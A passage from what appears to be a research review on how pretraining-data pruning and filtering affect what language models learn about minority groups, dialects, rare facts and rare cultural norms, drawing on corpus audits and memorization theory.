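The case for cutting hard text because it is noisy gets weaker as models grow. Mohri and colleagues added junk to their sample of Common Crawl, either random strings or real documents with the words shuffled. Models with 15 million parameters became worse at predicting ordinary text. With long enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled documents than without them, except when they amounted to eight times the original sample, the largest amount tested. But the researchers estimate that training on all of a 240-trillion-token crawl would beat training on text selected by a common set of filters only at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training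 runs so far. Developers therefore still have good reason to filter.

### What a coreset guarantees

In the formal definition of a coreset, each example in the subset *S* has a weight. Let *L*(*θ*) be the average loss on the full data of a model with parameters *θ*, and let *L*ₛ(*θ*) be the weighted average on the subset. Then *S* is an *ε*-coreset if, for every *θ*,

|*L*ₛ(*θ*) − *L*(*θ*)| ≤ *ε* *L*(*θ*).

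A model that minimizes loss on the subset therefore has a loss on the full data of at most (1 + *ε*)/(1 − *ε*) times the minimum possible on the full data. If *ε* is 0.005, pruning raises the average loss by no more than about 1%.

That guarantee covers only the average loss. If a group of texts makes up a fraction *g* of the data and the loss on all other texts stays the same, a rise of Δ in the average loss means the group's own loss rises by Δ/*g*. For a group that is 0.1% of the data, a 1% rise in the average allows the group's loss to rise by ten times the average loss.

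In practice, a model would fail completely on the group's texts long before reaching that limit. If the average loss is 2.5 per token on both the group's texts and everything else, a model that guesses at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8. If pruning reduced the model to random guessing on the group's texts, the overall average would rise by only 0.0083, or 0.33%, a third of what the guarantee permits. Perplexity on the full data would rise by about 0.8%, which is about the size of the improvements Marion and colleagues reported. A small gain on common text could therefore hide the loss of everything the model had learned about the group.

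*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) notes that coreset methods work poorly on large datasets and give only weak guarantees for problems like neural network training, where the loss can have many separate low points. In much of this research, "coreset" just means a subset chosen in the hope that a model trained on it will perform about as well as one trained on all the data.

### Minority patterns in classifiers

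*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of how such subsets affect minority groups. It uses ten classification datasets, eight of images and two of text, each containing a misleading feature that usually accompanies the right answer. In Waterbirds, for example, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A classifier can do well on average by looking at the background, but it will then fail on minority groups, such as landbirds photographed over water.

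The researchers scored every example in five ways. EL2N, the forgetting score, and prediction uncertainty come from a model's behaviour on the dataset. The other two scores measure the distance between an example's embedding and the centre of its cluster or of its class. The researchers chose subsets with five policies, taking the hardest examples, the easiest, those nearest the median, a stratified sample, or a random one. As a reference, they added a sixth policy that draws equally from every group, using information that developers normally lack. They balanced all the subsets between classes as far as the data allowed, and trained for the same number of steps at every subset size.

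Scores based on a model's behaviour often picked out the minority examples. EL2N and uncertainty ranked them well above chance on all five datasets in the main comparison, and the forgetting score did so on some. On Waterbirds, the forgetting score's average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts the minority examples first, was 23.9%, against 4.7% for a random ranking. The embedding scores were close to chance on the realistic datasets. On pictures of cars that usually appear beside a particular object, distance from the class centre scored 5.2%, against 5.0% for chance.

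The choice of policy therefore matters much more with the first kind of score. The researchers define a subset's bias level as the largest value of P(feature | class)/P(feature). It is 1 if the feature is unrelated to the class, and 1.9 if the feature appears in half of all pictures but in 95% of one class. For the car pictures, a random tenth of the data had a bias level of 1.92. Selecting the hardest tenth by EL2N lowered it to 1.54, and selecting the easiest tenth raised it to 2.0. When the scores were distances to cluster centres, the bias level was 1.92 or 1.93 whatever the policy.

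A less biased subset did not reliably produce a fairer classifier. The table shows the percent accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy when the subset is 40% of the data. In CivilComments, the classifier predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the misleading feature is the mention of a social group. In MultiNLI, it predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and the misleading feature is a negation word.

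| Dataset | Random | EL2N, hardest | EL2N, easiest | Cluster distance, hardest | Cluster distance, easiest | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.0 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 83.0 | 0.0 | 84.4 |
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 50.9 | 37.1 | 83.3 |
| Cars, nearby object | 52.0 | 54.0 | 49.6 | 42.0 | 44.0 | 61.6 |
| Cars, background | 44.8 | 52.0 | 15.6 | 43.2 | 26.4 | 64.0 |
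| Cars, several features | 16.8 | 23.2 | 7.2 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 50.4 |
| MetaShift | 73.8 | 78.5 | 58.6 | 73.3 | 56.9 | 78.5 |
| NICO | 44.0 | 44.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 40.0 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 41.7 | 78.9 | 71.1 |
| CivilComments (text) | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 | 77.8 | 79.3 | 72.0 |
| MultiNLI (text) | 60.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 55.2 | 58.3 | 57.6 |

Keeping the hardest examples by EL2N beat random selection on six datasets, tied on one and lost on three, including both text datasets. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that keeping the hardest examples generally makes subsets less biased, but on CivilComments the worst-off group's score fell 14 points.

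Very small subsets made up of the hardest 2% or 5% of the data had the lowest bias levels but often produced classifiers that performed poorly for every group. The easiest examples gave better average accuracy at these sizes, but the average hid worse results for the minority than random selection gave. To find out why, the researchers took the same number of examples from every group and varied only their difficulty. Choosing the hardest examples within each group made the classifier less fair than choosing at random. Noise probably explains part of this, since leaving out the hardest 3% helped in several cases where choosing the hardest examples first had failed badly.

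Pruning can also remove whole classes. Vysogorets and colleagues tested pruning methods on standard image collections, including one with 100 classes. A score that favours examples on which the model's predictions fluctuate during training gave some of the best average accuracy. But when it was used to cut the 100-class collection to a tenth of its size, it removed some classes entirely, and it tended to cut most from classes that were already difficult for the model. Sorscher and colleagues had also found that every score they tested made class sizes less equal. After partly balancing the classes to correct for this, they found no substantial differences between classes in a preliminary check.

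Vysogorets and colleagues propose a remedy called DRoP, which sets a quota for each class and prunes at random within the class to meet it. If *r* is a trained model's accuracy on a class and *d* is the fraction of the whole dataset to keep, the fraction of that class to keep is *d*(1 − *r*)/*Z*, where *Z* is a constant chosen so that the total kept matches *d*. Classes with more errors therefore keep a larger fraction of their examples. Removing half of the 100-class collection this way raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4% and lowered average accuracy by less than six points. Random choice within each class was important because the usual scores, which also tend to remove more from easy classes, keep unrepresentative examples of each class.

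All these models are classifiers, not pretrained language models. Dharmasiri and colleagues started from networks that others had pretrained on full datasets, so pruning affected only the last stage of training. A language model also has no fixed classes for a developer to set quotas for. The 24 topics in the *Olmo 3* pipeline are the nearest equivalent, but the river pilots' notice would share its topic with many thousands of other pages.

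The comparison between scores may still apply to pretraining, because perplexity, like EL2N, is calculated from a model's errors on the data. If text that goes against the dominant pattern also has high perplexity, then keeping the hardest text would raise the share of minority positions, and keeping the easiest or middle-scoring text would lower it. Nobody seems to have tested this on a pretraining corpus.

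### Selecting for variety

One response to these problems is to choose documents that together cover the corpus well, instead of ranking them one by one. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that filtering is useful mainly for discarding bad text at scale, and that a tiny "golden" subset lacks the variety that pretraining needs.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Best, Differently*, found the same problem with high scores. They ranked a web corpus by quality, selected between 100 billion and 900 billion tokens from the top, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each selection. The model trained on only the top 100 billion did worst on standard tests, and its text was also the most uniform, as measured by embeddings. The pattern held when they ranked text by perplexity. Training on the top 100 billion tokens gave 62.7% average accuracy,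 slightly below the 63.2% for random text, while sampling from the top 700 billion gave 63.9%.

Their own method has a language model rate a sample of documents on 11 qualities, such as coherence, depth, difficulty and factual accuracy. It combines the ratings into a few scores that are statistically unrelated to one another, then selects the documents that score highest on each. This raised accuracy to about three points above random selection. A document that is mediocre overall can now be kept if it is outstanding in one respect. But none of the 11 qualities concerns the position a document takes, so two excellent essays on opposite sides of a question would get similar scores.

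*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) selects web pages using leverage scores, which are high for data points unlike the rest. Models trained on quality-filtered pages were considerably worse at predicting computer code than models trained on pages selected this way, apparently because the quality filter had removed most pages with code. Adding code chosen for variety partly fixed this and gave the best overall results. The researchers could fix it because they measured performance on code separately.

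Pruning can also be designed to help rare content. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) studies how many facts a model can store. In a talk on the work, Talwar said that when the training data contain too many facts, a model recalls fewer than it has room for, and that the shortfall is worse when a few facts are very common and most are rare. The paper's methods choose data using only the training loss, and aim to make the frequencies more equal. Rare facts that stay in the data then make up a larger share of it. But the methods also limit the total number of facts, so the model may never see some of them.

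## Whose text is removed: audits of filtered corpora

An audit compares a corpus before and after filtering to see whether the filter removes some people's text more often than others'. Audits of several web corpora provide the most direct evidence on the first premise. But almost all of them cover word lists, toxicity classifiers and quality filters, and only a few include a filter that scores text by perplexity.

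The audits also differ in what they count. They mostly count mentions of a group or text written by its members, while the first premise is about statements of the group's norms. For example, a news story about a Quaker wedding mentions the group, and a Quaker's review of a lawnmower is text by a member. An encyclopedia article explaining that many Quakers refuse to swear oaths because they believe people should always tell the truth states one of the group's norms, whoever wrote it.

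### Text that mentions a group

C4's developers dropped every page that contained any word on a blocklist originally compiled to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares the corpus with a version made without the list. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 7.6%, but 21% of the tokens, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word.

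The researchers sorted a random 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers also used 22 patterns to search for terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. The list was most likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those with the word "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were not offensive or sexual. The list therefore worked as intended on most of these pages, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

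Other filters affect other groups. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied seven filters to five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They used software to find people's names, then looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. "Postcolonial" includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The Shutterstock list is the one used for C4, and a quality filter's reference is the collection it treats as good text.

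| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list: Shutterstock | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Word list: Hatebase | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Toxicity: Perspective | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Toxicity: FastText | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Toxicity: profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality: Wikipedia as reference | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
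| Quality: OpenWebText as reference | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Among people of the same origin, the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed more mentions of women than of men, except for one tie, while both quality filters removed more mentions of men. The quality filters also have a much larger effect because they remove far more text. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. By the figures in the table, the Shutterstock list would lower that share to 21.2%, and the filter based on OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted) would raise it to 24.7%.

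Toxic sentences made up a larger share of the text after quality filtering than before. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged (93.5% in the paper's prose). The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones.

Two filters of the same type can also treat the same group differently. In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) collected 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The Shutterstock list had flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For the Hatebase list, the figures were 3.5% and 5.7%, because it has no terms specific to transgender people. Since every sentence in the set had been flagged, these percentages show how many of the flagged sentences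 each list caught, not how often sentences about transgender people get flagged. Two students who read 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of the ones that a filter had flagged, but the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems gave different results.

A filter that doesn't screen for offensiveness can produce a similar pattern. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited DataComp, a collection of images and captions from the web. DataComp's standard filter uses a CLIP model to measure how well each caption matches its image, and keeps the best-matching 30%. In a sample of 12.8 million pairs, captions with terms such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity terms.

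Hong and colleagues also ran face-recognition software on 100,000 of the images. Among the roughly 11,000 with exactly one face, the software labelled 42% more faces male than female before filtering and 64% more afterwards. They call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter removes more from groups that were already less common. The pattern did not hold for every group. When they estimated race by comparing faces with a labelled set, images labelled Black passed the filter most often and images labelled Asian least often, with the white majority in between. All these labels come from software that makes more mistakes on some groups than on others.

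### Text that a group writes

Authorship is harder to audit because few web pages describe their authors, so Dodge and colleagues used dialect as a proxy. They estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model built from US census data on race and ethnicity and 60 million geolocated tweets. The C4 blocklist removed 42% of the pages classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. Training longer on the remaining text would only partly make up for such a loss.

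*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) applied the same model to 12 open corpora. Its counts for C4 imply that the blocklist removed 37% of the pages in African American Language, the paper's term for the dialect. Documents in the dialect made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of most of the corpora, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which is filtered for educational text.

They also checked the model's classifications, and the results weaken both audits. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 pages. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages the model had given a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Even among pages in the filtered corpus that did have the features, the readers thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker.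 Most of those looked machine-written, and some came from companies' social media accounts. The 42% removal rate therefore applies to pages with a certain vocabulary, and the rate for pages by African American authors could be very different.

The same problem affects a test of 16 automated filters, some of which score text by perplexity. Deas and colleagues ran them on equal numbers of web pages in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans, and 13 gave lower scores to the pages in African American Language. But they chose pages to which the model gave a probability of at least 80%, and the readers had found the dialect in fewer than a third of the C4 pages in that range. When the researchers instead used texts from known sources, 11 of the 16 filters gave higher scores to transcripts of real conversations than to song lyrics and tweets. Such transcripts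 are rare online, so how well a corpus represents the dialect may depend more on the choice of sources than on the choice of filter.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) scored 910,000 school newspaper articles from 1,410 US high schools with a copy of GPT-3's quality filter, which OpenAI had designed to prefer text resembling Wikipedia, books and popular web pages. Because each school's location is known, the scores can be compared with local demographics without guessing at the writers' dialect. Schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores, but the differences were small. A school's average score was one percentage point higher for each 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees, or for each doubling of home values. All the measured characteristics together explained 14% of the variation between schools.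 How many articles the filter would remove depends on where a developer sets the score cutoff.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owner's self-described interests, occupation and location from it, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. Six were quality filters and four were language identifiers, which developers use to select English text. The language identifiers gave low scores to pages from Asia even after the researchers controlled for topic and length, partly because some pages mixed English with another language. One identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe.

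Every filter favoured individuals over organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. For example, a set of simple rules on length, repetition and symbols removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. This is mildly encouraging for preserving rare norms, because a personal site seems more likely than a company's product page to express an unusual moral view.

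### Text that states a norm

None of these audits sorted documents by the norms they state, but some results give indirect evidence. In AboutMe, the same simple rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but only 19% from sites about law. They removed 16% of pages by people who called themselves counsellors or atheists, and 38% of those by illustrators. The fashion and art sites probably lost more because their content is mainly pictures. If text about conduct is more common on sites about law, counselling and belief, these rules increase its share of the corpus, which is the opposite of what the first premise predicts.

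The evidence for the premise is stronger for some kinds of norms. The C4 blocklist removed legislative debates on same-sex marriage, so it probably also removed some arguments about sexual ethics from both sides. The school newspaper audit suggests that a norm's wording could matter too. In 10,000 opinion pieces, using a first- or second-person pronoun lowered the quality score by about 5 points, while doubling the length raised it by about 9. Personal testimony usually uses "I" and advice often uses "you", so a short page telling readers how to treat a neighbour would score lower than a long article about the same duty. Politics had a larger effect, with a piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than one about food.

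An audit by topic can't show which positions a filter removes. The websites of a church that blesses same-sex marriages and one that condemns them would both count as religious. To measure each position's share of the documents on a topic, someone would have to label the position each document takes, before and after filtering. That would not require training a language model from scratch, and Dodge and colleagues have published C4 both with and without blocklist filtering.

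### What carries over to pruning

Most of these filters are not pruning methods, so the results may not carry over to pruning. Those for quality filters seem the most relevant to perplexity pruning, since both methods can favor text that resembles a standard collection, but a quality classifier's topic preferences are a poor guide to what perplexity pruning would remove. AboutMe included two filters based on Wikipedia, a classifier and a perplexity score, and their topic rankings had a correlation of only 0.38. The perplexity score's ranking was much closer to that of a language identifier (0.86).

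The disadvantage for nonstandard dialects does seem to carry over. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) found that the language model Llama-2-13B had higher perplexity on African American English than on comparable standard English. Even with half of its weights removed, the model had lower perplexity on standard English than the intact model had on African American English. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, compared versions of the same problems in the two dialects, so differences in subject couldn't explain the result. Across nine models, the average uncertainty about the next token was higher for the African American English version in 93% of pairs.

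As with the column in Patois, keeping the easiest or middle-scoring text would tend to remove dialect, while keeping the most surprising text would tend to protect it. Dropping easy text, however, would remove a lot of writing about law and religion, two subjects in which people often state norms explicitly. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the tenth of pages with the lowest perplexity, they kept 24% of the pages from legal sites and 19% of those from church sites.

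Almost none of this applies to deduplication by substring matching or MinHash, which doesn't depend on how standard the language is. Deduplication might even make the remaining African American Language more like everyday speech by removing repeated lyrics. About 12% of the C4 pages classified as being in the dialect share a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, which websites often repost.

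Semantic deduplication is different, as FairDeDup showed for images of people. Yang found that passages rewritten into five dialects by fixed rules had an embedding similarity of more than 0.98 to the standard versions. For real tweets and their standard rewrites, the average was 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated documents. A deduplicator with a threshold of 0.95 would treat most of the rule-based rewrites as copies. But Yang also used matched problems in African American and standard English to compare how training on each version would change a model's weights. The changes were less similar for two versions of the same problem than for two unrelated documents in standard English, so a model may learn something from the dialect version that it would not learn from the standard one.

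## Why rare text has to be memorized to be learned

Removing rare text changes what a model learns only if the model can't learn the same thing from the rest of the corpus. The second premise is that how well a model learns rare content depends on how much of it remains. Whether that holds depends on when other text can substitute for the text removed. The best-developed theory of this comes from research on classifiers.

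### Feldman's argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, tries to explain why neural networks fit nearly all their training examples, including odd and mislabeled ones. Standard theory treats this as a fault, because fitting noise shouldn't help on new cases. Feldman observes that real data are a mixture of many subgroups, most of them rare. Photographs of birds, for instance, differ in species, angle and background. Many subgroups will appear exactly once in a training set. If the other examples don't reveal the right answer for such a subgroup, the learner can do well on it only by memorizing that single example.

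When a subgroup has only one training example, memorizing that example is useful only if the subgroup is likely to come up again. With *n* training examples, a subgroup that makes up about 1/*n* of all cases is likely to come up again, while a far rarer one is not. But the learner has seen one example of each and can't distinguish the two cases, so it has to memorize the useless examples to get the useful ones.

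A small example adapted from one of Feldman's shows how much this can matter. Suppose a learner must answer yes or no about cases from 500,500 subgroups. The correct answer is always the same within a subgroup, but knowing it for one subgroup doesn't help predict it for another. Five hundred larger subgroups each make up 0.1% of all cases, and 500,000 tiny ones each make up 0.0001%, so each group accounts for half of the cases. In a training set of 1,000 cases, about 680 will be the only one from their subgroup, roughly 180 from the larger subgroups and 500 from the tiny ones.

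A learner that memorizes everything and guesses on subgroups it has never seen gets 34% of new cases wrong. If it also guesses on subgroups it has seen only once, it gets 43% wrong. Almost all of the difference comes from the 180 examples. Memorizing the other 500 improves accuracy by only about 0.025 percentage points, but the learner can't tell from the training set which examples belong to which group.

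Feldman proves a general version of this. A learner's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus *τ*₁ times the expected number of single examples it gets wrong, where

*τ*₁ = E[*α*²(1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[*α*(1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻¹]

and *α* is the frequency of a subgroup. In words, *τ*₁ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that appeared exactly once. In the example it is 0.00027, so a learner that guesses on 680 single examples, and gets half of them wrong, adds about 9 points to its error.

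The argument has two conditions that matter for norms. First, the learner must be unable to infer the answer from other examples. When a subgroup has many examples, memorizing an odd one is unnecessary and can be harmful. Second, fitting one example must improve the learner's answers on the rest of its subgroup, which Feldman calls coupling. The theory also measures success by average accuracy, so a custom that matters greatly to a few people has very little effect on that measure.

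### A test on photographs

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory on image classifiers. It trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, giving each network a random 70% of the images. For each image, it compared how often networks gave the correct label when they had trained on that image and when they had not. The difference was at least 0.3 for about 32% of the images, which were counted as memorized. Removing all the memorized images lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The memorized images were therefore more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled.

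The theory also predicts that memorizing an image helps a model classify particular new images that resemble it. Feldman and Zhang found that accuracy on 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the total, depended noticeably on at least one memorized training image. Of these test images, 1,298 depended on only one.

They then removed the influential training images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy on the test images that depended on them fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-point fall in overall accuracy. The strongest links between training and test images were mostly between near-duplicates or photographs taken together, so they are weak evidence about learning a subgroup. But more than 80% of the links were weaker, and most of those connected separate photographs that looked alike.

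### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang and colleagues adapted this measure to language models. Let *M*(*S*, *x*) be the share of tokens in document *x* that a model trained on the document set *S* predicts correctly from the tokens before them. The counterfactual memorization of *x* is

mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*S*, *x*) | *x* ∈ *S*] − E[*M*(*S*, *x*) | *x* ∉ *S*].

To estimate this, the researchers trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters for each of three corpora, each model on a random quarter of 2.1 million documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300, so the same 400 models gave an estimate for every document. Training two models that differ in a single document would work poorly, because chance differences between training runs would hide the document's effect, and every document would need its own pair of models. *Counterfactual*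 estimates can be made with less compute. *TRAP* (2026) shows that two models trained on opposite halves of a corpus give an estimate that is correct on average but noisy. That might be enough to compare whole categories of text, such as professional codes and recipes.

The documents with the highest scores were unusual in form, such as pages in capital letters, tables, and pages that mixed languages. Reports of specific events came next. One page, partly in Arabic, had a high score of 0.58. It gave the customary words for acknowledging the traditional owners of the land where a meeting takes place, but the mix of languages probably explains the score better than the custom does.

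Counterfactual memorization, unlike verbatim recall, tends to be lower for text with more copies. Among news articles with near-duplicates, its correlation with the number of duplicates was −0.39.

A text can score low either because other documents already taught the model what was in it, or because the model failed to learn it even when it was in the training data. The hardest documents scored low for the second reason. A page about a norm, for example, could score low because other pages make the norm obvious, or because the page is too garbled to learn from.

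Zhang and colleagues also measured influence, which is how much training on one document improves predictions on another. The largest effects were between nearly identical articles, and moderate ones were often between reports of the same event. Feldman's argument depends on influence that extends much further than this. A model that has memorized a page about a custom may predict a copy of that page better without giving better advice to someone who asks about the custom in other words. The researchers suspect that more capable models would show influence between texts that share a meaning but no wording. They trained small models for 60 passes over the data, far more than is usual in pretraining.

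### Rare facts, then and now

The best-known evidence about rare content concerns facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, correctly answered 25% of questions with 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000. The counts are rough, since in a sample of the counted documents, only about 60% contained relevant information. But question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because people given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

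To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained one 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4 and another on C4 without any document relevant to a chosen set of questions. This removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions with many relevant documents in C4 but hardly changed on those with few, because the original model was already bad at them. Pruning the last few pages about an obscure fact would therefore have made little difference to a model of that size.

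Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Newer results suggest this was far too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the passage before it, and as recalled if the model can also answer differently worded questions about it, including reversed ones.

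GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded between 95% and 98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of those from the most viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed. The gap in recall was much larger. Without reasoning first, the model could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from popular pages but only 63.3% of those from unpopular ones. Reasoning before answering cut that gap from 21 points to 12.5.

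These results don't show that a current model learns everything it reads. Developers favour Wikipedia and other websites copy it, so the facts on even an unpopular page may be much less rare than a custom described on five personal websites. Size also still matters, since *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that factual recall rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, across 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion. If larger models learn more from rare pages, they lose more when those pages are pruned.

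How much repetition a fact needs also depends on the model's design. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the atomic numbers of the elements. It got 17% right for the elements its corpus mentions least. The score rose to 83% when they added about 10% more parameters, drawn from a large bank in which each block trains only on documents about similar topics. They attribute the original low score to updates from unrelated text overwriting what the model had learned.

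### Do norms behave like facts?

If only one page in a corpus gives a person's date of birth, the model has to memorize the date to learn it, because it can't infer it from other people's birthdays. The model can usually infer norms from many pages, because people act on them, argue about them and complain when others break them, often without stating them.

If a pruner deleted every page that says people shouldn't lie, the corpus would still contain trials for perjury, complaints about dishonest sellers, novels in which a lie ends a friendship, and countless uses of "liar" as an insult. A model could infer from these that people generally consider lying wrong. In Feldman's terms, the model gains little by memorizing any one page that states the norm, because it can already infer the norm from the other examples. Knowing the norm wouldn't necessarily make the model honest, since the same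 corpus contains many successful lies.

Suppose that in one valley, visitors to a bereaved family say nothing about the death until the family has served them bread, and that only five pages in the pretraining data describe this custom. Other text about grief would lead a model to suggest offering condolences at the door, which would break the custom. If pruning removes all five pages, the model can't learn the rule from other text about kindness. If one page survives, the model has to memorize what it says and also apply it when someone asks what to say on a visit.

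A model that lacks the rule will probably still give an answer. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) asked OLMo-7B, an open model with a searchable corpus, to complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures would eat or wear. They checked whether the corpus specifically linked each answer to that culture. The model had learned more of these links for cultures the corpus mentioned more often, and none for some rarely mentioned cultures. Where it had no such link, it gave generic items, such as T-shirts, or items from better-documented cultures, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour. A model asked about the valley might likewise recommend flowers and a sympathy card, or the customs of a larger region nearby.

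Tests of etiquette suggest that norms pose a similar problem to food and clothing. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models on sensitivity to the customs of ten countries. The hardest of its six categories was symbolic taboos and gift-giving, which includes unlucky numbers and colours. The paper attributes the difficulty to the knowledge being implicit, specific to one culture and uncommon in mostly English training data.

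However, rarity can't explain every failure. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked Claude how to honour an elderly relative who had died. Even in Romanian, the answers never named the parastas (an Orthodox memorial service) or coliva (the sweet boiled wheat served at it), although both are well known in Romania. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which two small models have learned a taboo but break it when a question only implies the situation where it applies. Keeping the five pages about the valley would therefore let a model follow the custom but wouldn't make it likely to.

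The long-tail argument applies only to norms that a reader couldn't work out from the rest of the corpus, such as local customs, arbitrary conventions and the special duties of small professions. Pruning could weaken widely shared norms like honesty only by removing much of the text that implies them. No one seems to have measured counterfactual memorization separately for the two kinds of norm.

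Rare exceptions to common norms are the hardest to learn. An example is the river pilots' rule against taking money from a crew they have rescued, since most text about rescues treats a reward as a harmless way to say thank you. Memorizing the notice that states the rule helps if the model treats rescues by pilots as a separate subgroup. But if it groups them with all other rescues, the notice looks like an error among many consistent examples, and ignoring it gives better predictions on average.

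## Whether the number of exposures or the share of the corpus matters

The second premise leaves open whether learning depends on how many times a model is exposed to a norm or on the norm's share of the corpus. Pruning can lower the first and raise the second. If a developer cuts a corpus to a quarter of its size but keeps 40% of the texts that state some norm, one pass through the pruned corpus gives a model 40% as many exposures to the norm as one pass through the original, but the norm's share of the corpus is 1.6 times as large.

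The number of exposures and the share of the corpus are proportional unless training runs differ in length, so we can't tell from a single model which one matters. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the number of relevant documents, but within one corpus, a fact with ten times as many documents also has ten times the share.

### A worked example

In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 documents of equal length, 1,800 documents take the majority side on one question and 200 take the minority side. Of the majority documents, 1,000 are surplus copies. Deduplication removes 300,000 documents, including those copies but none of the minority documents. Difficulty pruning of the original corpus instead keeps 500,000 documents, of which 1,300 take the majority side and 50 the minority side. It could remove a larger share of the minority documents if many of them use unusual language.

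| | Unpruned | Deduplicated | Pruned by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus | 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 500,000 |
| Majority documents | 1,800 | 800 | 1,300 |
| Minority documents | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Minority share of the corpus | 0.020% | 0.029% | 0.010% |
| Minority share within the topic | 10% | 20% | 3.7% |
| Minority exposures, reading the corpus once | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Minority exposures in 1,000,000 document readings | 200 | 286 | 100 |
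| Majority exposures in 1,000,000 document readings | 1,800 | 1,143 | 2,600 |

Deduplication maintains or increases the minority side's presence on every measure. Difficulty pruning reduces it on every measure, but by different amounts. Minority exposures fall by three-quarters if the model reads the pruned corpus once, and by half if it rereads that corpus until it has seen as much text as the original contained. Rereading can't restore the minority side's share within the topic, because it repeats the majority documents just as often.

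### The same text in a longer run

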